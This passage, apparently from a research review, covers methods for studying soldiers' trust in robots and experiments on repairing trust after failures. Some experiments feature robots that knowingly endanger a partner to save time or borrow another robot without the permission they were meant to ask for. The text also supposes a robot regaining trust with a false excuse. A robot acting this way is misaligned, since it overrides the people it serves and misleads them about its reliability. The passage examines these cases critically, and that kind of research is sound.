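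The interviewer can also influence what people say. Aaron referred to "the whole thing about emotional relations with robots" before he answered, so he evidently knew what interested Carpenter. Asking soldiers whether they had ever named a robot also invites them to think of an example. Carpenter acknowledges that her presence may have affected the answers and argues that using a questionnaire alongside the interviews reduced the problem. But the questionnaire covered participants' backgrounds and their definition of a robot, so it could not confirm a story about a mission. The colleague who helped her with the transcripts could catch misread passages, but could not tell whether participants had remembered events correctly. Maintenance records or separate interviews with teammates would be better checks.

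Even someone who remembers a feeling accurately may not remember when it changed. Ben could have come to see robots as team members gradually over a deployment, or on the day one of them set off a bomb meant for him. To find out which, a researcher would have had to interview him more than once during the deployment.

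## Diaries and repeated interviews

Carpenter interviewed each bomb disposal specialist once, so she learned that Ben had come to see robots almost as team members, but not when his view changed. If he had written two lines about his robot every evening, a researcher could have looked up when it changed. In a diary study, people record events, feelings and judgements close to when they occur, over days or weeks. In repeated interviews, a researcher asks the same people several times what has changed. Both methods take far more of soldiers' time than a questionnaire, so they are worth using only if they reveal something that a questionnaire would miss.

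### What repeated entries add

When a soldier describes in week six how he felt about a breakdown in week two, the robot's performance since then can colour his account. He has little time to forget or reinterpret the feeling if he describes it the same evening. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* lists this as one of the main advantages of ecological momentary assessment, which means collecting repeated reports from people as they go about their lives.

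Dated entries also show the order of events. If a soldier's trust fell on Tuesday and the robot broke down on Wednesday, the breakdown did not cause the fall. If the breakdown came first, it still may not be the cause, since heavy rain could both block the robot's sensors and put the soldier in a bad mood.

Diaries can also separate changes within a person from differences between people. *Studying learning in the healthcare setting* explains this advantage using medical students' stress. A one-time survey can confuse the two. Suppose one soldier likes his robot and often sends it into ditches. It fails four times on some days and never on others, and he rates his trust at 5 out of 7 on the bad days and 7 on the good ones. A more cautious soldier uses his robot only on roads. It fails about once every two weeks, and he rates his trust at 2 on the days it fails and 3 on most others. A one-time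 survey of many such soldiers would suggest that failures raise trust, although each soldier trusts his robot less when it fails.

Some feelings vary more within people than between them. Nahum, Sinvani and colleagues (2023), in *Inhibitory control and mood in relation to psychological resilience*, followed 144 Israeli soldiers through two weeks of basic training. About 69 percent of the variation in mood came from changes in each soldier's mood over time. Part of that variation is noise, and trust in a robot may be steadier than mood.

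### Choosing when to ask

The simplest diary has entries at fixed times, such as every evening. These fit easily into a routine, but a soldier's trust after dinner may differ from his trust while the robot is entering a building. Researchers can instead signal him to write at unpredictable moments, which covers more varied situations but may interrupt him at a bad time. Or they can ask him to write after a particular event, such as taking over the controls. He then describes the event while it is fresh, but he has to decide whether a small fault counts. If he writes only after failures, researchers have no entries from uneventful days for comparison.

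Combining methods makes up for some of these weaknesses. *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers* reviewed 61 studies of people trying to quit smoking and found that 40 used both signals and event entries.

A device can also detect the event. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 Europeans wore activity trackers that triggered a survey after 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking or running. They were somewhat more likely to answer these surveys than ones sent at random times. A robot could likewise trigger a question after an unexpected stop, waiting long enough for any danger to pass.

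Interviews should begin before soldiers start working with the machine. *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement* (2022) describes a study in which children read aloud to a robot at home, with seven interviews per family over five weeks. The first was a week before the family began using the robot, so the researchers knew how the child read without it. Another followed the first session with the robot, and the last four were weekly.

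Before a deployment, an interviewer could ask soldiers what they expect of a robot. Webb and Hunt recommend a quick trust survey at this stage, along with training on how the robot makes decisions. Researchers should take their first measurement before that training, or they will mistake its effect for the soldiers' starting opinion. During the deployment, they can ask a soldier why his or her trust rating fell from 6 to 2 on a particular day. Afterwards, they can ask for the whole story again and compare it with the earlier accounts to see how much soldiers forget or revise.

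### Soldiers who have kept diaries

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had soldiers keep a daily diary about an autonomous teammate. The closest is probably the US Army exercise in which 11 members of a platoon rated their trust four times over three weeks. But soldiers have kept diaries about mood, sleep and stress, and those diaries give an idea of how many entries researchers can expect.

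The Israeli recruits did not have their phones during training, so their commanders handed the phones out every weekday morning and evening. Each entry took about three minutes. Nahum and colleagues report a completion rate of 57.6 percent, which is 1,153 entries divided by 2,002 "days". But the recruits were supposed to make two entries a day, which would be 20 each over ten weekdays. They averaged about 7.5, so they may have completed only about 37 percent of the schedule.

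Shorter questions may help soldiers keep responding. Monti, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and usability of microinteraction ecological momentary assessment using a smartwatch*, gave watches to 28 US service members with a history of brain injury. The watch vibrated and showed one question, which the wearer could answer with a tap and then submit. Participants answered 77.4 percent of the scheduled questions over two or three weeks. They were outpatients at a rehabilitation centre, though, and soldiers on a field exercise might answer fewer.

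Even a one-minute daily survey can be too much to keep up for several months. Shields, Teckchandani and colleagues (2023), in *Daily survey participation and positive changes in mental health symptom scores*, asked 394 Royal Canadian Mounted Police cadets to complete a survey every day of a 26-week course. The median cadet completed 24 surveys. Civilians in less demanding settings do better. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, people completed about 85 percent of morning and evening entries over two weeks. Howard and Lamb (2023), in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, found that students' completion fell gradually over the term.

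| Participants | Schedule | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 144 Israeli recruits | Two entries each weekday for two weeks | 57.6% as reported, perhaps about 37% of the schedule |
| 28 US service members | One-tap questions through the day for two or three weeks | 77.4% |
| 394 Canadian police cadets | One entry a day for 26 weeks | Median of 24 entries, or about 13% of days |
| Civilians | Two entries a day for two weeks | About 85% |
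| 196 university students | 182 surveys over 14 weeks | 76.5% overall, falling from 88.9% to 70% |

Pen-and-paper diaries can work in the field. Bulmer, Corrigan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising Psycho-Physiological Responses and Relationships during a Military Field Training Exercise*, had 62 Australian Army trainees rate their exertion and sleep every evening for 15 days, eight of them in the field, including a night without sleep. The trainees' ratings of exertion and sleep quality were more useful for explaining their well-being than the energy expenditure recorded by their wrist monitors. But the researchers averaged the daily entries into four phases before analysing them, so they could not show how one day affected the next. Researchers studying trust would need to keep the daily entries separate in their analysis.

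Cobb, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal volume and volume asymmetry prospectively predict PTSD symptom emergence*, analysed monthly online logs in which 107 US soldiers in Iraq recorded stressful events and symptoms, completing about 11 logs each on average. Monthly logs are too infrequent to capture a loss of trust in a robot that lasts only two days, but the study shows that researchers can follow individual soldiers through a long deployment.

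### Daily trust among gig drivers

A study of gig drivers comes closer to a diary of trust in a machine. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for firms such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. After each day's driving, the drivers rated their trust in the tool on a five-point scale and compared their earnings with its estimate. Thirty-three of the 51 completed all seven days.

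Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it estimated. In the researchers' equation, this difference starts at 0.54 points and shrinks by 0.12 points a day, so it disappears by about the fifth day. The drivers may have learned to treat a poor day as bad luck, or those who took it badly may have dropped out, leaving the more forgiving ones. Interviews might have settled this, but Chen and colleagues invited only drivers who had finished the seven days.

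They also counted a driver as no longer relying on the tool if he missed the next day's survey. That would be a serious mistake with soldiers, who may miss an entry because they are out on patrol with the robot. The tool was also not much like a teammate, since its estimates were averages of past earnings and the researchers deliberately avoided emphasising to drivers that it used AI.

### Robotic Journaling

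Diaries contain only what soldiers noticed and chose to write down. A robot's log covers much more, but it is full of codes and abbreviations that few social scientists can read. In *Robotic Journaling*, Ho, Morrell and colleagues (2025) describe a method for turning such logs into plain English. They tried it on records from a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that sent walking robots, drones and other machines into mines, caves and tunnels for a DARPA competition.

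The method has four steps:

1. Researchers collect the logs and label them by date and place. These logs combined the robots' status messages with operators' commands and remarks, so they were already partly a human diary.
2. Researchers meet operators and engineers to write a codebook. For example, "LO front end" turned out to mean software that uses laser scans to work out where the robot is.
3. Researchers translate the logs. They began line by line, which produced stilted text, and later combined several lines into a paragraph about what had happened and why it mattered to the team.
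4. Researchers analyse the result with whatever method suits their question. Ho and colleagues used grounded theory, in which researchers build themes from the text instead of starting with a hypothesis.

The method reduced 536 pages of logs from 151 days of field tests to 228 pages of narrative. One theme was "asymmetrical accountability", where operators were held responsible for failures that began in the system. The paper explains the method but does not report how anyone's trust changed.

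The translation can lose important details. In one example, the log records that the operator's display froze and that part of the mapping system crashed. The narrative includes the frozen display but omits the crash and all the times, both of which a researcher studying trust would need. Ho and colleagues translated by hand and hope to automate the work with a language model, though people would still have to check its output.

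To match such a record with soldiers' diaries, researchers would have to keep the original times beside each paragraph and set the robot's clock to the same time as the diaries. Whoever writes the narrative should not read the diaries first, because they might be tempted to make it fit.

Suppose the log shows that a robot stopped for six minutes at 14:20 because its radio link dropped. That evening, one soldier writes that the robot "quit on us again" and lowers his rating by two points. Another blames jamming and leaves his rating alone. A third doesn't mention the stop. The diaries show that the same event meant different things to the three soldiers.

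Mismatches can be just as informative. If the log contains a serious error that no soldier wrote about, the squad may be trusting the robot too much. If a soldier complains about a failure that is not in the log, the soldier may not have understood why the robot did something it was designed to do, such as stopping for a person in the doorway.

### A study of 24 soldiers over 21 days

Suppose researchers follow 24 soldiers in four squads of six, each squad with its own robot, through a 21-day exercise. Every morning, each soldier rates from 1 to 7 how much he trusts the robot for that day's work and notes how he slept. Every evening, he rates his trust again, records any failures, notes how annoyed or afraid he was, and may add a sentence of his own. *Virtual first* reports that a US military sleep programme asked slightly more than this of its participants for ten days. The researchers also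 interview each soldier before the exercise, around day 10 and at the end, which makes 72 interviews in all.

If 24 soldiers are each asked to write two entries a day for 21 days, the researchers could receive up to 1,008 entries. At 70 percent completion, they would receive about 706, or 29 per soldier, but that rate may be optimistic. They would receive about 581 at the Israeli recruits' reported rate, and only 373 at 37 percent.

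Even 706 entries would yield far fewer measurements of change, because to see how trust changed from one evening to the next, researchers need ratings from both. If soldiers miss 30 percent of entries at random, researchers will have both ratings for only 49 percent of the 480 possible pairs, or about 235.

Researchers could then analyse the evening ratings with a simple multilevel equation:

T(i, t) = b₀ + u(i) + b₁ × T(i, t−1) + b₂ × F(i, t) + e(i, t)

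- T(i, t) is soldier i's trust on the evening of day t.
- b₀ is a constant that helps set the average soldier's usual level of trust.
- u(i) is an adjustment for soldier i, positive if he tends to trust the robot more than the others do.
- b₁ is how much of yesterday's trust, T(i, t−1), carries over to today.
- b₂ is the effect of each failure today, and F(i, t) is the number of failures.
- e(i, t) is whatever the equation doesn't explain, such as a bad mood or a careless answer.

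For example, let b₀ be 2, b₁ be 0.6 and b₂ be −0.8. With no failures, an average soldier's trust settles at 5, because 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5. The trust of a soldier whose u(i) is 0.4 settles at 6. One failure lowers the average soldier's trust from 5 to 4.2. If nothing else goes wrong, it rises to 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8 over the next three evenings. Recovery takes longer when the carry-over, b₁, is larger. If b₀ is 0.5 and b₁ is 0.9, trust also starts at 5 and falls to 4.2, but after three evenings without another failure it has recovered only to 4.4.

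The equation is multilevel because it groups diary entries by soldier. Each soldier would supply about ten usable pairs of evening ratings, and researchers can use them all without treating them as if they came from ten different people. The equation still mixes the effect of seeing more failures than other soldiers over the whole exercise with the effect of seeing more than one's own average on a given day. To separate them, researchers can replace F(i, t) with two terms, the soldier's average number of failures and that day's difference from the average.

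Cobb and colleagues separated soldiers' average exposure to traumatic events in Iraq from monthly changes in that exposure. Among soldiers with high average exposure, those with a larger right hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. But its size made no detectable difference to how soldiers reacted in months that were worse than their own average. An analysis that combined the two effects would have obscured this difference.

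The equation treats every failure alike, but *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which the first failure lowered trust most. The paper also cites an experiment in which people's trust in a robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. To account for these effects, researchers could add terms for the first failure and for the number of days worked together.

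A robot's performance may affect a soldier's trust, but trust may also affect performance. A soldier who trusts his robot may give it harder jobs, at which it fails more often, so researchers should record how difficult each job was.

### Missing entries and guarded answers

The most obvious objection to a diary is the burden on soldiers. *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research* (Davanzo, d'Huart and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 477 articles in which asking more often each day did not lower completion, and paying participants raised it. But the Canadian cadets skipped most days although the survey took only a minute, so short entries do not guarantee completion. Researchers should drop any question whose answer is already in the robot's log.

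A worse problem is that soldiers may skip entries on the days that matter most. Suppose a soldier's trust is 5 on 15 quiet days and 3 on six bad days, when the robot fails and everyone is busy. He completes 80 percent of entries on quiet days and 40 percent on bad ones. His overall completion rate is a respectable 69 percent, but researchers would miss more than half of his bad days and estimate his average trust at 4.7 instead of 4.4.

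The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Shields and colleagues suspect that cadets wrote more when training was less demanding. In *Understanding the biopsychosocial knee osteoarthritis pain experience*, missing entries in a two-week diary were unrelated to patients' pain or mood. Nahum and colleagues found that a recruit's mood at one entry did not predict whether he would miss the next, and concluded that entries were missing at random. But their test cannot rule out that something between the two entries, such as a bad afternoon, both lowered his mood and kept him from his phone. Researchers studying trust in a robot could at least check its log to see whether soldiers missed more entries on days when the robot failed.

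Keeping a diary can also change what it is meant to record. Cadets who completed more entries had larger drops in symptoms of anxiety and depression. Monitoring themselves may have helped, or healthier cadets may have been more willing to write. But the knee patients' pain ratings did not change significantly from week to week. Chen and colleagues left questions about distrust until the last day because they feared that asking earlier would affect how drivers used the tool. Listing a robot's failures every night could make a soldier look for them, so researchers would again need comparison squads that answer only at the start and end.

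Secrecy limits which devices soldiers can use and what they can write. Monti and colleagues switched off the watches' wireless connections and transferred the answers each week by scanning a code on the screen. They also told participants not to respond when it would be risky, such as while driving. A paper diary emits no signal, but an enemy who captured it could learn when the robot tends to fail. Soldiers could use codes for places and types of fault, and researchers could keep the key elsewhere. The robot's log would need the same protection, since it may show where the squad has been.

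Soldiers may also fear their superiors, who could punish them for admitting that they ignored a robot's warning. In the underground tests, operators were blamed even for faults that began in the system. Bulmer and colleagues kept senior ranks out of the briefing at which they recruited trainees. The researchers in Iraq also kept unit leaders away and had an ombudsman present, and 39 of the 223 soldiers who attended did not consent to take part. The Israeli arrangement made collecting entries practical but involved commanders in the study every day. For a robot diary, someone outside the chain of command should hand out the devices, and researchers should tell soldiers beforehand which answers they would have to report.

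Finally, 24 soldiers is a small sample, and the number of entries makes it look bigger than it is. If each of the four robots fails once every three days, the whole study contains 28 failures. Six soldiers may write about each one, but they saw the same breakdown and probably talked about it afterwards. A study of this size could describe how trust changes in four squads and roughly estimate how failures affect it, but it could not reliably show why one squad recovers faster than another.

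### When short surveys would do as well

Whether a diary is worth using depends partly on how long changes in trust last. In the worked example, a failure lowers trust by 0.8 points. If the carry-over is 0.6, only 0.02 points of that loss remain a week later, so a weekly survey would usually miss it. At 0.9, nearly half of the loss remains after a week, and a weekly survey could detect it with far fewer questions than a diary. Nobody yet knows which value is closer to the truth for soldiers and robots. Diaries can record short-lived changes that a one-time survey would miss, as in the earlier five-day example, but we don't yet know how common such changes are.

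A few short surveys can be enough to track slower changes. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) used six questions to follow students' trust in GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. After a lecture session with the tool, 49 percent trusted it more and 17 percent trusted it less. After extended use, decreases in trust became more common. A survey given only after the lecture would have missed this, but the researchers didn't need daily entries to find it. *Measuring the Impact of Operational Stress* (Wisén, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) used questionnaires before, during and after a military deployment to follow stress, burnout and sleep. An army that only wants to know whether trust is higher in the third month than in the first could also use a few questionnaires.

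On a six-month deployment, researchers could ask soldiers one question a week for most of the time, and have them keep a daily diary for a week when they first receive the robot and again after a software update or a serious failure. None of the 61 smoking studies used short periods of daily entries in this way, but they suit soldiers, who are unlikely to keep writing every day for half a year.

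## Experiments on repairing trust after a failure

A diary may show that a soldier's trust in a robot fell on Tuesday and returned by Friday, but not why. The robot may have explained its mistake, or it may just have worked well on Wednesday and Thursday. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers can give some participants an apology or explanation after a failure and withhold it from others.

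Most of these experiments follow the same plan. The machine works well for a few minutes, then makes a scripted mistake. Depending on the participant's group, it then apologises, explains the mistake, promises to do better or carries on without comment. Participants rate their trust after each stage, and the researchers compare how much trust recovers in each group.

The comparison matters because trust can recover without an apology. In the Minecraft experiment, operators' trust in their vehicles returned to its earlier level after about half an hour of further work. In the Delft block-building experiment, nobody can tell whether trust recovered because of what the teammate said about its mistake or because its next instructions were correct.

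Kox calls a repair attempt informational if it gives facts, such as the cause of a failure, and affective if it appeals to feelings, for example by expressing regret. Her experiments, part of research for the Dutch defence ministry, tested such messages in video-game versions of military missions.

### A missed enemy

In the first experiment, 66 people, mostly students, had to get back to base through hilly country while short of ammunition. A hidden experimenter controlled a four-legged robot that advised them three times whether to take shelter or keep moving. Its first advice was right. The second time, it reported no enemies, but one then appeared, shouting, and the edges of the screen turned red. Participants had to shoot him before continuing.

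The robot then told all participants that its advice had been wrong. Some heard only this, while others also heard an explanation (the robot had misclassified the enemy because he was carrying an ally's weapon), the words "I am really sorry", or both. After the robot gave its third piece of advice, participants rated their trust before learning whether that advice was right.

Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 when the enemy appeared and rose to 4.44 after the message. The table shows the strength of the evidence that trust rose in each group. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if trust had not really changed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

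| Robot's message | Participants | p-value for the change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Admission only | 14 | 0.199 |
| Admission and explanation | 18 | 0.142 |
| Admission and regret | 16 | 0.056 |
| Admission, explanation and regret | 18 | Below 0.001 |

Kox concludes that regret was crucial and that adding an explanation made it work better. However, only the full apology reached statistical significance, and regret alone narrowly missed it. Before the robot apologised, participants about to hear the full apology had also lost more trust than those about to hear only regret or only an explanation, although everyone's mission had been identical up to then. A group that gives unusually low ratings by chance tends to give more typical ones next time, whatever message it hears. The group that heard only the admission finished with higher trust than the group that heard the full apology.

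Participants also rated how likely they were to follow each piece of advice. The average rating fell from 6.09 for the second piece to 4.43 for the third, and neither regret nor an explanation made a detectable difference. A soldier might therefore feel better about a robot that apologises and still be reluctant to do what it advises.

Some participants told the researchers afterwards that the explanation had made them more comfortable. Others became uneasy when they learned that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities, which is a reasonable response.

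### A change of route

A robot can also lose trust by doing something its partner did not expect. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, argue that this will happen more often as people tell robots what to achieve and leave them to work out how. In their experiment, which is also a chapter of Kox's thesis, 82 people, mostly students, followed a robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies at a set time. On the way they counted red and blue barrels that might be bombs.

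During a training mission, the robot kept to the planned route and crossed a river by a bridge. On the next mission, it left the route. Half the participants heard no explanation, while the others heard that the robot had found a faster way because the river had dried up.

Immediately after the turn, participants who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than those who had not. Trust stayed steady in the first group and fell in the second. The explanation did not noticeably add to participants' workload or make them worse at counting barrels. The explanation is more likely to have caused the difference in trust than spoken updates in general, because participants trusted the talking robot no more than the silent one during training, when everything went to plan. Still, the silent robot gave no spoken updates, so its general silence may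 have lowered trust.

The mission's result mattered at least as much as whether the robot had given an explanation. Half the participants read that they had crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early. The rest read that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and that they had missed the helicopter. At the end, the successful robot scored 1.6 points higher than the unsuccessful one, while the advantage from explaining had shrunk to 0.8 points. Part of the 1.6-point difference may be due to chance, because the participants whose mission succeeded already thought the robot was more benevolent before they knew the result.

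Explaining the detour also did not reduce the loss of trust when the detour failed. The US Army Research Laboratory has similarly found that a robot's reliability mattered more to people than an explanation of its reasoning. If a robot repeatedly leads a squad into hazards, better explanations are unlikely to keep the squad's trust for long.

### An error and a deliberate choice

In Kox's next experiment, the partner attributed a failure to either an error or a decision. Forty-four students each scouted two areas with a guide who was supposed to steer them away from explosives. Half had a robot guide and half had a human soldier, both characters in the game. On each mission, a bomb went off a few metres ahead after the guide's second piece of advice.

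After the explosion in one mission, the guide said its sensor had been too weak to detect the bomb. After the explosion in the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because the team was losing time, knowing that this exposed the participant to danger. The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale, combining robot and human guides.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
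|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the failure was explained as an error, participants' belief in the guide's benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely. When it was explained as a choice, their belief in its integrity barely changed, and their belief in its benevolence fell by another half point. The second explanation did not repair trust, but participants correctly learned from it that the guide would risk their safety to save time, so they were right to stop believing that it put them first.

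The recovery in ability ratings is harder to justify. Participants rated the guide as more able after hearing that its sensor could not detect the bomb, although this gave them good reason to expect another explosion. Kox found that some participants thought of the guide and its sensors as separate things. That distinction is not much use to a soldier walking behind a robot, because either a bad sensor or bad judgement could get him killed.

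The wording of the two messages may have exaggerated the difference between error and choice. The guide that blamed its sensor also said "I failed to advise you correctly", but the guide that had chosen the fast route never said it was wrong. A fairer test would include a guide that made the same choice and then called it a mistake.

In Kox's experiment, participants reacted in much the same way to the robot and the human, but in the Delft experiment, overall trust fell much further when the human made the mistake. Kox's experiment could easily have missed a difference, because it had 22 people per group and its two game characters could say very little. Kox suspects that soldiers would judge the choice less harshly than students did, since soldiers may be more willing to put the mission ahead of their own safety.

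### A refusal to help

A robot may also have to turn down a request because it is doing something more urgent. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a 20-minute game in which they and a robot put out fires in a building. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined to come because it was helping someone else get out of the building, which the player could not see.

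Half the players received a message from the robot that said only "I'm busy," while the others read that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases, the robot became available again after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

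The explanation did little to prevent the initial fall in trust, but it helped trust recover. Over the rest of the game, trust returned almost to its earlier level in the group given the explanation and about halfway in the other. If the researchers had stopped measuring trust right after the refusal, they would probably have concluded that explaining was useless. Webb and colleagues suggest that an immediate emotional reaction to rejection may be separate from the more considered judgement that follows.

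Results from a longer questionnaire, Schaefer's scale, were less encouraging. Trust fell by 6.4 points among players who read "I'm busy" and by 5.8 points among those who read the explanation. These falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues treat the second as a sign of recovery because it was not statistically significant. Players first completed this scale before they had practised with the robot, so some of the change may come from getting to know it.

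"I'm busy" is also a rude reply during a fire, so some of the benefit may have come from the politer tone. Testing a polite refusal that gave no reason would have shown how much.

### A promise backed by less autonomy

All the repairs so far used only words. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft, Kroon (2025) tested whether a robot could regain trust by giving up some of its authority. Thirty people from Kroon's social network led a simulated search for disaster victims with two robots. One, RescueBot, was supposed to ask the participant before borrowing the other, HelperBot. About four minutes in, RescueBot took HelperBot without asking.

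RescueBot then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also began recommending actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let these participants stop RescueBot from using HelperBot at all.

| Average trust score | Before the violation | After the violation | End of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and less autonomy | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

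Trust kept falling with both approaches, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Kroon suspects that the button kept reminding people of what RescueBot had done. Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it, but five of those nine had lifted the ban by the end.

The experiment had other problems that could have lowered trust. The simulation slowed down severely as the mission went on, and RescueBot sometimes stood idle waiting for an answer to a message the participant had missed. Some participants seem not to have minded the violation, or not to have noticed it. One wrote that the robots had acted entirely on his or her decisions.

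Giving people more control over a robot they distrust can help even if their trust stays low, so Kroon's results do not refute Webb and Hunt's case for doing so. But a robot that asks before acting takes up more of the soldier's attention.

### Why the results conflict

The "no repair" groups heard quite different messages in each experiment. Kox's robot admitted its mistake to everyone, so her experiment measured what regret and an explanation add to an admission. Webb and colleagues compared an explanation with a brush-off, and Kroon compared a promise with a promise plus something else. An explanation will look more effective when compared with a brush-off than with an honest admission, even if it restores the same amount of trust in both cases.

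The type of violation may also affect which repair works. Kox cites research by Sarah Sebo and colleagues in which an apology worked best after a failure of competence and a denial worked best after a breach of integrity, but another study found the opposite. In the simulated teamwork study with ethical violations, neither worked. Kox left denials out of her own experiments because she thinks AI agents should not lie, even to restore trust.

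Researchers also disagree about where a machine should place the blame. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment in which trust recovered best when the robot attributed its failure to outside causes and worst when it blamed its own integrity. Kox cites a study in which an agent that looked like a machine did better by blaming circumstances, while one that looked human-like did better by accepting responsibility. Her own robot's explanation about the borrowed weapon did a little of both, so it is hard to say which theory it supports.

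The psychologists Richard Pak and Ericka Rovira offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They treat trust repair as a form of persuasion, whose success depends on the listener's state as well as the message. As Kox summarises their argument, an explanation contains a lot of information, so it works only when people have attention to spare. An expression of regret is easier to take in under a heavy workload, but its effect may be less stable.

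This would explain why an explanation alone did little just after a gunfight but worked during a fairly calm walk to a supply drop. It could also explain the delay in the firefighting game, if players had no time to think about the robot's reason until they had dealt with the fire. If this is right, an army would do better to have the robot keep its message short during the action and give the full explanation at the after-action review.

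But this account fits the results only in hindsight, since none of these experiments varied how busy people were. Kroon did measure workload, though only at the end. Among participants whose robot gave up some autonomy, those who reported a heavier load regained more trust or lost less of it (a correlation of 0.56). Among those who heard only a promise, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.32). With 15 people in each group and a single measure of workload, this evidence is too weak to rely on. A proper test would give the same apology or explanation to people with easy and demanding tasks, then ask about trust again the next day to see which effect had lasted.

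It is also unclear when a robot should apologise. Kox cites an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which an apology failed when the robot gave it immediately after its mistake, and worked only when the robot waited until people next had to decide whether to trust it. In Kox's own experiment, the robot apologised soon after its mistake, before giving any new advice, and trust still seemed to recover.

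### When restored trust is a mistake

Most of these studies count a repair as successful if trust goes up, which is the right measure only if trust had fallen too low. Kox acknowledges that her experiments had no fixed level of reliability to compare with participants' ratings, so they cannot show whether a repair left trust better calibrated.

In several of these experiments, the message raised or protected trust whether or not the robot deserved it. Participants who heard that the river had dried up kept trusting the robot, even those it was leading into quicksand. Until the final screen, those participants saw the same things as the others. The firefighters never saw the person the robot was supposedly rescuing, so a robot with a false excuse would presumably have recovered just as much trust.

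Guo and Yang's formula shows how this could affect trust over many tasks. The example uses the same weights as before, 1 for a success and 4 for a failure, and assumes that apologising after every failure halves its weight to 2. The table shows where trust eventually settles.

| Robot succeeds | Without apologies | With apologies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the time | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
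| 50 percent of the time | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The apologies raise trust in a good robot and a bad one by the same amount, so they don't help soldiers tell the two apart. The calculation assumes that the tenth apology works as well as the first, which is doubtful. Even so, if trust rose after a software update that added apologies, the rise would give a commander no reason to think the robot had improved.

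A specific explanation can do better. Suppose a squad trusts a robot at 0.6 in all conditions, and then learns that the robot missed a gunman because its thermal camera fails in smoke. If trust rises to 0.8 in clear air and falls to 0.4 in smoke, the squad knows when to rely on the robot. A questionnaire only about overall trust might still give 0.6, leading researchers to conclude that the explanation failed.

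Researchers could test for this by adding one more condition to the usual experiment. After the same failure and the same message, half the robots would have the fault fixed and half would still have it. A good trust-repair method would raise trust in the fixed robots and leave it low in the faulty ones, or at least help people notice the difference sooner. Some explanations would have to differ between the two groups, because only the fixed robots could honestly say that the fault was gone.

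Webb and colleagues would accept "good enough" trust after a failure on a dangerous mission. That goal reduces the risk of overtrust but does not remove it.

### Repeated failures and longer missions

All of the new experiments described here ended within about an hour, and most included a single violation. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert instead tested repair strategies over several violations. According to Webb and colleagues, none of the strategies fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity or returned trust to its starting level. They add that the violations may have been too close together for trust to recover between them. On a long mission, a robot that failed once a week would leave more time for trust to recover, but soldiers would also have more time to notice that the robot had not improved since its last apology.

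Kox's experiment with the two explosions offers limited evidence about the effect of a second failure. Average trust was lower on the second mission whichever explanation came first, falling from 3.6 to 3.2 for participants who began with the sensor error and from 3.4 to 3.3 for those who began with the deliberate choice. The researchers had told participants that the second guide was a different robot of the same kind, so distrust may carry over from a failed robot to its replacement. Participants could also have been tired or have guessed that another bomb was coming.

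Kox lists the effect of repeated apologies as an open question. She expects people to become irritated by the same message in the same tone, and to treat it as a gimmick if the machine keeps making the mistake it apologized for. A language model could vary the wording, but soldiers might then only take longer to notice that the fault remained.

There is just as little evidence on behaviour. Participants in Kox's experiments could not disobey the robot or take another path. She tried to fix this with a virtual-reality maze in which people could ignore a drone's directions, but technical problems and unexpectedly low compliance left her with too little usable data. These studies therefore don't show whether soldiers who say on a questionnaire that they trust a robot again would follow it.

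The experiments also leave out what the unit itself does to repair trust, such as replacing the sensor or limiting the robot to supply runs for a few days. Known remedies seemed to help in the F-16 study, but it had no comparison group to show how much. An army could run that comparison during a three-week exercise. After each failure, some squads would get only the robot's apology, some a repair and a briefing from the mechanic, and some both. Their trust a week later, and the jobs they then gave the robot, would be more useful to a commander than a trust rating taken two minutes after an apology.

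## How team norms and culture shape trust and its repair

Most of the apology and explanation experiments involved one civilian and one machine. A soldier belongs to a unit with its own habits for admitting mistakes, and he hears what its other members think of the robot. Either could affect whether his trust recovers after a failure.

### The same apology for civilians and soldiers

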